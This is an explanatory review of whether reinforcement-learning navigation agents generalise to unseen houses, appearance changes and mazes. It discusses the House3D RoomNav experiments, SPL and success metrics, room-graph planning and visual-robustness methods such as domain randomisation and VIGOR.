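# Whether reinforcement-learning agents generalise semantically: evidence from altered visuals, mazes and unseen buildings

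## What it means for a navigation agent to generalise

A navigation agent is a program that steers a real or simulated body through a place it perceives only through its sensors. Suppose an agent trains in twenty houses, starting each attempt at a random spot with the word "kitchen" as its goal, until it gets there nearly every time. It then finds the kitchen in a twenty-first house. It may have learned something about houses in general, such as that a stove marks a kitchen, that corridors lead to more rooms, or that a bedroom it has already searched needs no second visit. Or the new house may just resemble one of the first twenty, and the route it learned there happens to work.

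Either way the agent ends up in the kitchen, so we can't tell from its success alone which explanation is right. This set-up comes from *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, in which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained agents in either 20 or 200 simulated houses to find five types of room, then tested them in 50 other houses. They built their simulator, House3D, because they considered recoloured scenes and small mazes too weak a test of this kind of generalisation.

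### Learning from reward

These agents learned by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives an observation (here a camera image) and picks an action, such as a step forward or a turn to the left. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. An episode is one attempt, from the starting spot until the agent succeeds or runs out of time.

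For the kitchen task, Wu and colleagues penalised collisions and rewarded arrival. An agent rarely reaches the target room early in training, so they also rewarded every step that shortened the remaining path to it. The agent received this extra reward only in training, and at test time it had only its sensors and the name of the room.

Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. In a house whose plan the policy has already learned, a two-step detour to look through a doorway therefore slightly lowers the return and has no benefit. The training procedure does not account for a twenty-first house, where that look might be the only way to find the kitchen.

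The agent also never sees the whole house at once, a condition called partial observation. Murphy gives the example of an image of a door, which could correspond to many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The agent therefore needs memory, both to choose the right action and to avoid searching the same room twice. Savva, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *MINOS*, an early simulator of indoor scenes, point out that an agent without memory can only react to its present view and cannot build an internal representation of the building. The usual remedy at the time was a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next.

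An agent in a new house also lacks information in a less obvious sense. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure unambiguously. In a fixed set of training zoos, the robot can learn every map perfectly, so map-reading earns the higher return and training selects it. In a new zoo, the map is just as informative, but the robot may misread it. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been the better policy. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that limited training makes a new environment partially observed even when the sensors show everything.

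Similarly, the kitchen agent can recognise a house from its first few images and replay a stored route, or it can look into rooms until it finds a kitchen. In the twenty training houses, replaying the stored route works better.

### A scene as a context

Defining "new houses" precisely requires a way to describe a whole collection of houses. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment by its states, the available actions, the effect of each action, and the rewards. In the contextual version, everything except the set of actions may depend on a context *c*, which stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes. In a video game with generated levels, *c* is the random seed that determines the level.

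A bare seed changes many things at once, and Kirk and colleagues count this against benchmarks that consist of nothing but seeds, since it makes generalisation along any particular factor very hard to measure. For a house it is more useful to write the context in three parts:

$$c = (a, \ell, g)$$

Here *a* is appearance, which consists of colours, textures and lighting and affects only what the camera shows. The layout *ℓ* is the arrangement of walls, rooms, passages and obstacles, which determines where the agent can go. The goal concept *g* determines what earns the reward. The agent receives *g* as a word and has to get the rest from its sensors. The three parts overlap slightly. For example, a fridge is an obstacle, a patch of white and a sign of a kitchen, so it belongs partly to each.

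Navigation tasks differ mainly in the goal:

- In PointGoal navigation the agent must reach a position given as coordinates relative to itself.
- In object-goal navigation it must find and stop at any instance of a named object category, such as a chair.
- In room-goal navigation it must reach a room of a named type, as in the kitchen case.

Now let *J*(π, *c*) be the return that a policy π can expect in context *c*, and let *p* be a probability distribution over contexts. The expected return over the distribution is

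$$R(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[\,J(\pi, c)\,]$$

With twenty training houses, one goal and equal chances of each house, this is just the average over the twenty. The generalisation gap is performance on the training scenes minus performance on held-out scenes, meaning scenes that training never used:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, p_{\text{test}})$$

Navigation studies often use the success rate instead of the return. If an agent finds the kitchen in 90% of episodes in the training houses and 40% in held-out ones, the generalisation gap is 50 percentage points.

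An agent can have a small gap and still perform badly in new houses. One that scores 45% in training and 40% in new houses has a tenth of the gap in the example above, but is no better at finding kitchens in the new houses. The gap also shrinks if the test houses happen to be easier, for example because they are smaller. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend judging an agent first by its test performance and using the gap as a supplement.

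### Houses of the same kind and houses of another kind

Where the held-out scenes come from matters as much as whether they are new. In the milder test, training and test scenes come from the same distribution. For example, twenty houses might be drawn from a pool of similar ones for training and the rest kept for testing. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents this way on generated game levels. They allowed no further learning at test time and used the gap between training and test performance to measure overfitting. For object search in buildings, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, also recommended drawing training and test buildings from the same distribution, so that agents trained in homes are tested in homes.

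Even this arrangement produces a gap, because twenty houses are a small sample of all houses. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the gap to the limited number of training environments, because a policy that maximises return on them typically overfits, even when those environments come from the test distribution.

The harder arrangement uses scenes of a different kind, such as single-storey houses for training and office blocks for testing. In a middle case, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, the test combines familiar features in a new way. For example, every flat in the training set might have a white kitchen and every bungalow a wooden one, while the test is a flat with a wooden kitchen. When the test goes beyond the training values altogether, they see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning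 to generalise correctly without added prior knowledge or adaptation. Researchers still use this distinction. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for instance, adopts the survey's scheme of one set of contexts for training, one for tests inside the training distribution and one for tests outside it.

Success in a house the agent has already explored is a different result from success on first entry, so a "new" environment also has to be new to the agent. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, found that some protocols gave the agent no exposure to the test scene, while others gave it days or weeks of training there. They asked researchers to measure and report this exposure.

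### Three kinds of transfer

An agent might generalise to a new house in three separate ways, one for each part of the context. Appearance transfer means that performance holds up when colours, textures or lighting change but the layout does not. Layout transfer means that performance holds up when the arrangement of space is new. Concept transfer means that the agent can recognise and use the goal concept in new instances, such as a kitchen unlike any in training, or for goal categories absent from training. Wu and colleagues use the broader term semantic generalisation for layout and concept transfer together.

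An agent can have one kind of transfer and lack another. For example, an agent that looks for the kitchen might navigate by a depth sensor and have a stored route through each of its twenty houses. Repainting the houses would not affect it, because the sensor doesn't register colour. But if the kitchen were moved to the other end of the building, the agent would still go to the old location, so it has appearance transfer but no layout transfer.

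A different agent might search any floor plan room by room and stop when it sees red tiles, because all twenty training kitchens had them. It can find red-tiled kitchens in new layouts, but it walks through a white kitchen without stopping. The tiles are a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts reward in the training scenes but not in general. Another agent might generalise in how it recognises kitchens but not in how it searches for them. It identifies every kitchen as soon as one comes into view, but in a house larger than it is used to, it circles between the hall and the living room and never reaches the kitchen.

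Something close to the red-tile case occurs in current systems. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested an object-goal agent on goal categories absent from its training. The agent had learned by imitating demonstrations, now the dominant method for that task. It came within 0.25 m of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it walked past the goal without stopping. When they gave the same policy the true names of the objects in view and the true distance to the goal, success rose to 89%. So the agent's ability to search carried over to the new categories but its ability to recognise the goal largely did not, although some of the improvement may have come from the distance information.

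An ordinary held-out house has new paint, a new floor plan and a new kitchen, so testing an agent there does not separate its ability to handle each change. PointGoal navigation removes the need to recognise rooms, because the goal is a pair of coordinates. Success at reaching them is therefore no evidence that an agent can tell a kitchen from a bathroom.

### Success rate and SPL

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent meets the task's condition for success. With *N* episodes, and *S* equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

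$$\text{Success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

This ignores how long the agent wandered about. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL. Each success counts for the length of the shortest path, *l*, divided by the longer of that and the path the agent took, *p*:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\, l_i)}$$

Three invented episodes of the kitchen task show how the scores come apart.

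| Episode | Shortest path | Path taken | Outcome | Success | Share of SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 10 m | Stops in the kitchen | 1 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 m | 15 m | Tries two bedrooms, then stops in the kitchen | 1 | 6/15 = 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 m | 30 m | Enters the kitchen after 5 m, walks on, never stops | 0 | 0 |

The success rate is 2/3, or about 67%, and SPL is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.40.

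The third episode fails because Anderson and colleagues require the agent to signal that it has finished, so that it gets no credit for merely stumbling on the goal. Wu and colleagues instead end an episode in success once the agent is inside the target room and has had a suitable object in view for two consecutive steps. Under that rule, the third episode could well end at 5 m as a perfect run, and the same behaviour would then score a success rate of 100% and an SPL of 0.73.

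Distance rules vary as well. Anderson and colleagues suggested a threshold of twice the agent's body width. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) accepts a stop within 1 m of the object, from a pose where the object can be in view. Liu and colleagues require the agent to be within 0.25 m of a spot from which the object fills more than 5% of the image. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable until the reader has checked which rule each paper uses.

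Batra and colleagues list some quirks of SPL. An agent that crosses 30 m of building and stops just outside the permitted radius scores zero, the same as one that never moved. Turning on the spot does not lower the score. In object search, SPL uses the shortest path to the nearest instance, so an agent that overlooks the chair beside it and finds another upstairs succeeds but gets a low SPL.

Liu and colleagues leave SPL out of their main results because, they argue, the shortest path is not a fair reference for a task that requires search. Their objection also applies to measuring the generalisation gap with SPL. In a training house, an agent can score close to 1 by replaying a memorised route. In a new house, even an ideal searcher has to open some wrong doors, so its SPL will drop even if its search skill transfers fully.

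## The House3D argument and its experiment

In the first version of the House3D paper, from January 2018, the argument that Wu and colleagues make comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful home robot has to work at once in a house whose design and contents differ from those in its training.
2. Earlier studies of navigation tested generalisation only on "pixel-level variations or small mazes".
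3. Scenes that differ only in those ways give the agent very similar images, so it can pass by memorising and needs no grasp of what a scene contains.
4. So researchers need environments with many scenes that differ in structure as well as in looks.

The third premise holds for colour, since a stored route still works after repainting. It is weaker for mazes, because a stored route fails when a program generates a new maze for each episode. Such mazes can provide evidence of layout transfer but hardly any of concept transfer, because they can't test whether the agent recognises a kitchen.

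The conclusion also combines two easily confused needs. Researchers have to test an agent in structurally new scenes to find out whether it generalises, and they may have to train it in many such scenes to make it generalise. The argument supports the need for better tests fairly directly, but whether agents need more training scenes is an empirical question, and the House3D experiment mostly addresses that question.

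### What earlier studies had tested

The second premise can be checked against the papers it describes, and if anything it understates the problem with the oldest of them. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained and evaluated their agents in the same five mazes, the largest a grid of 9 by 15 cells. The starting point changed, and in some versions so did the goal, but the walls stayed in place. An agent without memory did well where the goal was fixed, which is the sort of success that Wu and colleagues distrusted. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that the agent might have stored a reactive policy in its weights or learned to follow walls.

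The premise is less fair to Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. Six of their 13 game levels were navigation tasks on a fixed map, and they noted that an agent could encode such a maze in its network weights. But three other levels generated a new maze for every episode, so the agent had to explore a layout it had never seen. Another level, a game of laser tag, randomised the opponents' colours to stop agents from relying on them. "Pixel-level variations or small mazes" describes all this accurately enough, but it omits that some of the mazes were new.

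Parisotto and Salakhutdinov (2017), in *Neural Map*, went further and tested agents on layouts not used in training. They held out 1,000 random two-dimensional mazes. In the video game Doom, they trained agents on one map and tested them on six others, each a three-by-three grid of rooms. A torch at the start showed the agent which of two coloured towers to find. The best agent found the right tower in 78.3% of episodes on the training map and 66.6% on the new maps, where random actions succeeded in 22.1%. The mazes are small and have no rooms resembling a kitchen, but they do test transfer to new layouts.

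Work on language learning from the same period fits the description even less well. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to follow written instructions to pick out objects. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), the agent applied words for relative size to new shapes almost perfectly, and words for light and dark to new colours less well but clearly above chance. *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* (2018) lists the Hermann study among those that tested agents on instructions absent from training. This concept transfer is narrow, since it concerns the properties of single objects and a house demands more, but it goes beyond a change of pixels.

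So the premise is right that nobody in this group had tested an agent on an everyday concept across many realistic buildings, but wrong if it means that nobody had tested new layouts or new uses of a concept. Eight months later, most of the same team described the field more carefully, citing Mirowski and colleagues for testing agents in their training environments and Parisotto and Salakhutdinov for training on random mazes.

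### From semantic generalisation to augmentation

The paper's emphasis changed between versions. The January 2018 version centred on "semantic-level generalization", in which training and test scenes look different but share high-level concepts. It contrasted this with changes of colour, which it presented as too easy a test.

The April 2018 version centres on augmentation, which means adding variety to the training data. Wu and colleagues now distinguish three levels of it. At the pixel level they change colours and textures, as in domain randomisation; at the task level they train one agent on several goals; and at the scene level they add more houses. They argue that an agent in a new house has to cope with both low-level changes, such as colour, and high-level ones, such as layout, and that each kind of variety in training should help with the corresponding kind of change.

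Recolouring has thus gone from a poor test to a useful part of training. These views are consistent, since a weak test can still be a helpful exercise. But the April version's claim, that agents trained with more variety succeed more often in new houses, differs from the January one. The April claim could be true even if the agents had learned nothing that deserves to be called semantic.

### The RoomNav task

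House3D takes its houses from SUNCG, a collection of 45,622 3D house models that people designed on a computer. The houses range from studios to a 155-room building and average 8.9 rooms. For their RoomNav experiment, Wu and colleagues used 270 of them (0.6%), split into training sets of 20 and 200 houses and a test set of 50. They picked these by hand for being well connected, large enough to explore and full of possible targets.

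The test houses are new to the agent, but they come from the same collection as the training houses and were selected by hand in the same way. The two sets probably also share furniture. SUNCG contains about 5.7 million objects, all copies of 2,644 models, so the average model appears more than 2,000 times. A stove in a test kitchen may well be one the agent saw in training, in a different position. RoomNav is therefore a good test of whether the agent can handle new arrangements, but a much weaker test of whether it can handle objects that look unfamiliar.

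The five goals are kitchen, living room, dining room, bedroom and bathroom, and the agent has 100 steps to reach the right one. Once there, it must have a relevant object, such as a bed in a bedroom, in view for two steps, and the object must fill at least 4% of the image. This condition was meant to exclude agents that wander into the right room by luck. It does so only in part, because an agent that wanders into a bedroom will often face the bed for two steps without having recognised anything, and the episode then ends automatically.

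The agent receives a reward of 10 for success, a penalty of 0.3 for each collision and a penalty of 0.1 for each step outside the target room. During training only, it also receives a shaping reward of at most about 0.7 per step for getting closer to the target. This reward is calculated from the true floor plan, so it favours the shortest route even where an agent new to the house could not know it. Wu and colleagues found that stronger shaping improved results in both the training and test houses, although one might expect it to encourage memorising.

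They compared two kinds of agent:

- The LSTM agent has a recurrent network, which gives it a memory of the episode. It chooses among 12 fixed movements and turns, and it learns by A3C, a method in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel.
- The CNN agent has no memory beyond its last five images. It outputs continuous movements, and it learns by DDPG, which trains one network to estimate how good an action is and adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

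Each came in a plain and a gated form. The plain form simply appends the room name to the features that the network extracts from the image. In the gated form, the room name acts as a set of dimmer switches on those features:

$$h = x \odot \sigma(f(y))$$

Here *x* is the list of image features, *y* is the encoded room name, and *f* is a small network that turns *y* into a list as long as *x*. The function σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. When the goal is "kitchen", the network can reduce a feature that responds to beds and leave one that responds to stoves at full strength.

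The agents also received different visual inputs, with some given only a colour image of 120 by 90 pixels, some colour plus depth, and some depth plus a segmentation mask. The mask replaces each pixel's colour with a label for the object it shows, such as "stove". House3D generates the mask from the true labels in SUNCG, so it contains no errors.

### Results in the unseen houses

With 20 training houses, the agents overfitted badly. Wu and colleagues report that success was drastically lower in the test houses than in training, especially for agents with colour input. Among these, the gated LSTM agents did better than the plain ones in the training houses but worse in the new houses, so gating had mainly improved memorisation.

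With 200 training houses, the gap between training and test performance shrank for every agent. This was partly because 200 houses are much harder to learn than 20, so performance in the training houses fell a good deal, particularly with colour input. Wu and colleagues report a large improvement in test success only for the agents with segmentation masks. The smaller gap with colour input is therefore weak evidence for their thesis.

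The lengths of successful episodes give a little more evidence about agents with colour input. After training in 20 houses, the gated LSTM agent with colour and depth averaged 41.0 steps per success in the training houses and 29.8 in the new ones. An agent that moved at random averaged 14.2 and 13.3, so the new houses were not much smaller. In unfamiliar houses, the trained agent probably found mostly rooms that were close by. After training in 200 houses, it averaged 35.6 and 33.8 steps, so it seems to have reached somewhat further into new houses, although less direct routes could also explain the longer successes there.

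The gated LSTM agent with mask and depth input, trained on the 200 houses, had the best result in the 50 unseen houses, with 35.8% success. The gated CNN agent with the same input and training houses reached 29.7%. The abstract of the April version instead reports an improvement of "over 8%" in success rate over baselines with raw colour input. That comparison can't show what the extra houses contributed, because the best agent also has better input. An agent with a segmentation mask only has to learn that the code for "stove" goes with the word "kitchen", and then search, without having to recognise a stove by sight. Its score is therefore mainly evidence about search in new layouts, because the mask already supplies the visual half of concept transfer.

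Success also varied a lot by room. These are the percentages in the unseen houses for the two gated agents with mask and depth:

| Target | LSTM agent | CNN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dining room | 50.4 | 42.5 |
| Living room | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| Kitchen | 37.9 | 31.6 |
| Bedroom | 33.5 | 27.6 |
| Bathroom | 21.2 | 17.4 |
| All targets | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Wu and colleagues suspect that dining rooms and living rooms are easy to find because they are large and well connected, and that bathrooms are hard because they are small and less accessible. If so, part of the score measures geometry. Someone walking through a house at random would also end up in the living room more often than the bathroom, so without a random baseline for each room, we can't tell how much of the 50.4% depended on the agent being told "dining room". The team also trained the agent to predict which type of room it was in, but this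 didn't help in either the training houses or the new ones. They attribute this to the distance reward, which already provided strong guidance.

None of these figures has error bars. Random variation between episodes alone gives the 35.8% figure, measured over 2,000 test episodes, a margin of about two points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because those episodes took place in only 50 houses and because another training run could have produced a different policy. Wu and colleagues call A3C relatively unstable. The LSTM agent's six-point lead over the CNN agent is probably more than noise between episodes, but it can't be attributed to memory alone because the two agents also differ in learning method and available movements.

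Even with perfect labels for everything in view, the best agent succeeded in only 35.8% of attempts. Some of what it learned seems to have carried over to new houses, but it fell far short of a person's ability to find the kitchen in a stranger's house.

### Recoloured copies against distinct houses

If the argument is right and structure matters more than looks, training on 200 different houses should prepare an agent better than training on the same few houses in 200 colour schemes. In the April version, Wu and colleagues came close to testing this. They recoloured the small set's 20 houses to make 200 scenes and compared these with the large set's 200 distinct houses. Both sets have the same number of scenes, but the large set has ten times as many floor plans. Agents trained on either set were tested on the same 50 houses.

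The House3D paper shows the outcome in a bar chart and gives no numbers for it in the text. Whatever the outcome, the experiment's design limits what it could show. Recolouring an object changes neither its distance from the camera nor its category, so the depth image and the segmentation mask stay the same. An agent that sees only mask and depth therefore gets the same input from the 200 recoloured scenes as from the original 20 houses. The comparison is informative only for agents that see colour, and those agents struggled most to learn from 200 distinct houses.

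The two sets also differ in more than layout. The distinct houses have more floor plans, but also more furniture, more ways of arranging it and a wider range of natural colour combinations. If agents do better after training on them, any of these differences could be the cause. Isolating the effect of layout would require moving only the walls while keeping the furniture and surfaces the same, or varying the furniture inside fixed walls. The comparison can support the broad claim that adding new houses helps agents more than recolouring existing ones, but not the narrower claim that agents learned how houses are laid out.

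### Planning over a graph of rooms

Later in 2018, four of the same people, with Aviv Tamar and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, tried to give the agent this knowledge explicitly. *Learning and Planning with a Semantic Model* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes their system, LEAPS, which combines eight policies with a small graph. Each policy is trained by reinforcement learning to reach one type of room (the original five plus office, garage and outdoors). The graph has a node for each room type, and each link holds the probability that the two types it connects are close together.

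The graph starts with estimates of how likely different rooms are to be near each other in a typical house. To get these, the team let an agent wander at random through the training houses for 300 steps at a time and counted which rooms it reached from which. The estimates are sensible, in that bathrooms tend to be near bedrooms and kitchens near dining rooms.

In a new house the agent then revises these probabilities as it goes. Every 30 steps it checks which room types it has just visited. If it visited both ends of a link, that counts as evidence for the link, and if it visited only one end, as evidence against. The evidence is noisy, because the agent may simply have failed to get through a door. LEAPS assumes that it misses a real link 15% of the time and sees a false one 0.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a link with probability *p* drops after one failure to

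$$p' = \frac{0.15\,p}{0.15\,p + 0.999\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose the agent has learned from the training houses that the garage is next to the outdoors with a probability of 0.8 (an invented figure). Its estimate falls to about 0.38 after one failed attempt and 0.08 after two. It then picks the chain of rooms with the highest product of probabilities, heads for the next room in the chain, and plans again 30 steps later. In one of the team's examples, an agent whose target is the outdoors tries to get there directly and then through the garage. Both attempts fail, so it lowers its estimate for the garage, goes to the living room instead and finds the way out from there.

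The whole graph has 38 adjustable numbers, 36 for the links (the team added a ninth node for "unknown") and two for the noise. The team compared it with a recurrent network of over 10,000 parameters that received the same information and chose the next room in the same way. LEAPS did better, with the largest relative gains for distant targets, three or four links away. The team reports success rates over 5,750 test episodes only as curves, this time with confidence intervals. It notes that LEAPS falls back to exhaustive search in a random maze, as one would expect, since no room type there predicts its neighbours.

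*Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the successor paper, gives exact numbers. Its agent used the same kind of graph, replanned every 10 steps, and was tested on 5,689 tasks in the 50 unseen houses. The table shows success rates in per cent, and "links" is the number of steps from room to room on the true graph of the house.

| Agent | 300 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps, target 1 link away | 1,000 steps, target 3 links away |
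|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.2 | 13.0 | 24.3 | 9.1 |
| Learned policy alone | 13.1 | 22.5 | 60.8 | 7.6 |
| Policies with recurrent controller | 19.9 | 37.0 | 71.0 | 24.1 |
| Policies with room graph | 23.1 | 41.1 | 73.7 | 29.2 |

These rates are not comparable with the 35.8% from RoomNav, because this test has more room types and includes many distant targets. They are still relevant to the original experiment, because the "learned policy alone" is an improved version of the 2018 House3D agent. It far outperforms random actions when the target is one link away, but does no better than random when the target is three links away, even when allowed 1,000 steps. So the plain reinforcement-learning agent had learned to reach nearby rooms, and could do this in new houses, but it had not learned to search a house.

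The graph roughly doubles the success rate of the policy alone, mostly because it helps the agent keep track of the house it is in and plan accordingly. This skill is useful but needs little prior knowledge of how houses are typically organised. To test how much that knowledge contributes, the team replaced all the learned probabilities with 0.5, so that the agent entered each new house with no idea which rooms go together. Without the knowledge from the training houses, success fell only from 23.1% to 20.9% at 300 steps, and from 41.1% to 40.4% at 1,000.

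Planning every 10 steps mattered more. When the interval was 30 steps, as in LEAPS, the success rate at 1,000 steps fell to 29.7%, compared with 28.2% for the recurrent controller.

Giving the system a perfect planner that knew the true connections of the house raised success at 1,000 steps only from 41.1% to 46.3%. Replacing the learned policies with a hand-designed routine that moves towards nearby targets raised it to 88.6%. So the system was held back by the policies that reinforcement learning had trained to reach the next room from camera images. These figures cover only unseen houses, so they don't show whether the policies transferred poorly or were already weak in the training houses.

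Finally, the team made the agent decide when it had arrived, instead of letting the simulator end the episode. The success rate dropped from 41.1% to 17.3% with the graph, and from 22.5% to 8.6% with the policy alone. RoomNav in 2018 had let the simulator end the episode, so its 35.8% success rate would presumably have been lower, perhaps much lower, if the agent had had to decide when it had arrived.

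### The dispute over the houses

Planner 5D, a Lithuanian company that runs a home-design website, sued Facebook and Princeton University in 2019 over the SUNCG houses. The company claimed that Princeton computer scientists had scraped more than 45,000 of its files to create the dataset, according to Futurism's *Finders Keepers*. The company also alleged that they had bypassed its terms and conditions to do so, and that Facebook then made its own copy, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Value of training datasets in AI technology* (2021).

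MLex's *US judge likely to deny summary judgment motions by Meta, Princeton* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the judge tentatively ruled against deciding the case for the defendants without a trial. The parties settled before trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order of Dismissal* (2025) ended the case on 13 May 2025, and Planner 5D cannot bring the same claims again. The settlement terms are confidential, and the order does not mention public access to the houses. Anyone repeating the comparison between 20 recoloured houses and 200 distinct ones would do better to plan on using a different set of buildings.

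## Tests that change only how a scene looks

A held-out house changes everything at once, so the obvious alternative is to change one part of the context and leave the rest alone. The tests in this section keep the layout *ℓ* and the goal *g*, replace the appearance *a* with a new one *a′*, and measure how much performance falls:

$$\text{Drop} = J(\pi, (a, \ell, g)) - J(\pi, (a', \ell, g))$$

The same policy makes both sets of attempts from the same starting points, so a reliable difference must come from the new appearance.

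Many agents, including some built in 2026, fail tests that change only colours. Wu and colleagues had thought such tests too easy, because an agent could pass by following a memorised route.

### How a policy comes to depend on irrelevant pixels

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right. They made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an agent's actions. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds in the background. These change as the player advances, so an agent can use them to predict what to do next in a level it has already practised.

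Song and colleagues then trained agents that saw only the scoreboard, and these agents still reached the training target. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The gain is modest, but the unseen levels also had new layouts, and covering the scoreboard does not help agents with those.

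To study the effect without new layouts, they built observations from a relevant and an irrelevant part:

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the true state, such as the positions of the agent and the objects. The function *f* turns it into features that mean the same thing in every scene. The function *g*<sub>θ</sub> turns the same state into features that depend on the scene θ, such as background and texture. The function *h* combines both sets of features into one observation. The dynamics and rewards are the same for every θ.

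The irrelevant part is computed from the true state, so within a single scene it can be as informative as the relevant part. For example, in a house that never changes, a patch of blue wallpaper by the kitchen door identifies the location as well as the door does.

A simplified version of their linear example shows why a trained policy still relies on the background. Suppose the right action is *s*. The policy receives two numbers, *s* and θ*s*, and outputs *k*₁*s* + *k*₂θ*s*. In the training scene, θ = 1.

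1. The two inputs are equal in training, so any weights with *k*₁ + *k*₂ = 1 give perfect actions. This includes a policy that reads only the background.
2. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, changes both by the same amount each time. If they start at zero, they both end at ½.
3. The error is now zero, so training stops changing the weights, and the background keeps half the influence.
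4. In a new scene with θ = −1, the policy outputs ½*s* − ½*s* = 0, whatever the state.

Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version of their linear problem, gradient descent can't remove the irrelevant component. In the full linear problem, the generalisation gap grew as they added irrelevant dimensions.

Another experiment measured how many scenes a policy could memorise when shown only the irrelevant part of each one. A standard convolutional network could memorise 30 scenes but not 50. A network of nearly the same size, with extra connections that skip layers, could memorise two but not five. So how much a policy relies on the background depends on the network as well as the number of scenes.

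### Randomisation, augmentation and consistency

In the two-number example, training in equal numbers of scenes with θ = 1 and θ = −1 fixes the problem. The average squared error is then proportional to (*k*₁ − 1)² + *k*₂², which is smallest when *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 0. The background no longer predicts the right action, so the best policy gives it no weight.

Domain randomisation applies this idea in a simulator by giving scenes random colours, textures or lighting during training. Image augmentation takes less work because it edits the picture after the camera has taken it. Typical edits shift the picture by a few pixels, change its colours or blend in an unrelated photograph.

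Both methods work only if the random changes cover the changes the agent will meet. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) added domain randomisation to the training of a navigation policy, and its success in unseen scenes fell from 64% to 54%. Every randomised training scene had a floor of one uniform colour, and they attribute the drop to the policy adapting to plain floors and doing worse on textured ones.

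A consistency loss acts on the network's internal features directly. It penalises the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, when two versions of the same frame come out differently. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, use this one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \frac{z^{ws}}{\|z^{ws}\|} - \frac{\mathrm{sg}(z^{w})}{\|\mathrm{sg}(z^{w})\|} \right\|^2$$

Here *z*<sup>w</sup> is the encoding of a frame after a small shift, and *z*<sup>ws</sup> is its encoding after a small shift and an even blend with a random photograph. Dividing both encodings by their lengths makes the loss depend only on their directions. The "stop-gradient" operator sg treats *z*<sup>w</sup> as a fixed target, so training only pulls the encoding of the heavily altered frame towards that of the lightly altered one. An encoder that gave the same output for every image would have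 a loss of zero, so the method needs other losses that force the encoder to keep what matters for reward.

### Robot control and manipulation

Park and colleagues designed VIGOR for agents that plan with a learned world model. It builds on TD-MPC2, which encodes an image, predicts how the encoding will change under different sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. If a strange background distorts the first encoding, the error carries into every later prediction. VIGOR therefore also trains the predictions to match across augmented versions of a scene.

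They trained agents on clean images in six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and four robot-arm tasks from the Robosuite simulator. They then tested the agents, with no further learning, under seven kinds of distraction. Three change the colour of the agent, the background or the light. Two move the light, either to a new position or in a circle during the episode. One shifts the camera, and one plays a video in the background.

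In the control suite, each kind of visual change has two levels of difficulty. The video covers only the sky at the easy level and everything except the agent at the hard level. The moving light turns by 0.9 degrees per step at the easy level and 1.8 at the hard level. The robot-arm tests combine several changes in one scene and add a third level, "extreme".

Under the hard video, TD-MPC2 fell to a normalised score of about 0.05, which is close to total failure. It scored about 0.32 when the background or the light took on a hard new colour. These are the mean returns over all distractions and difficulty levels:

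| Method | Control suite | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| SRM (best earlier method) | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |

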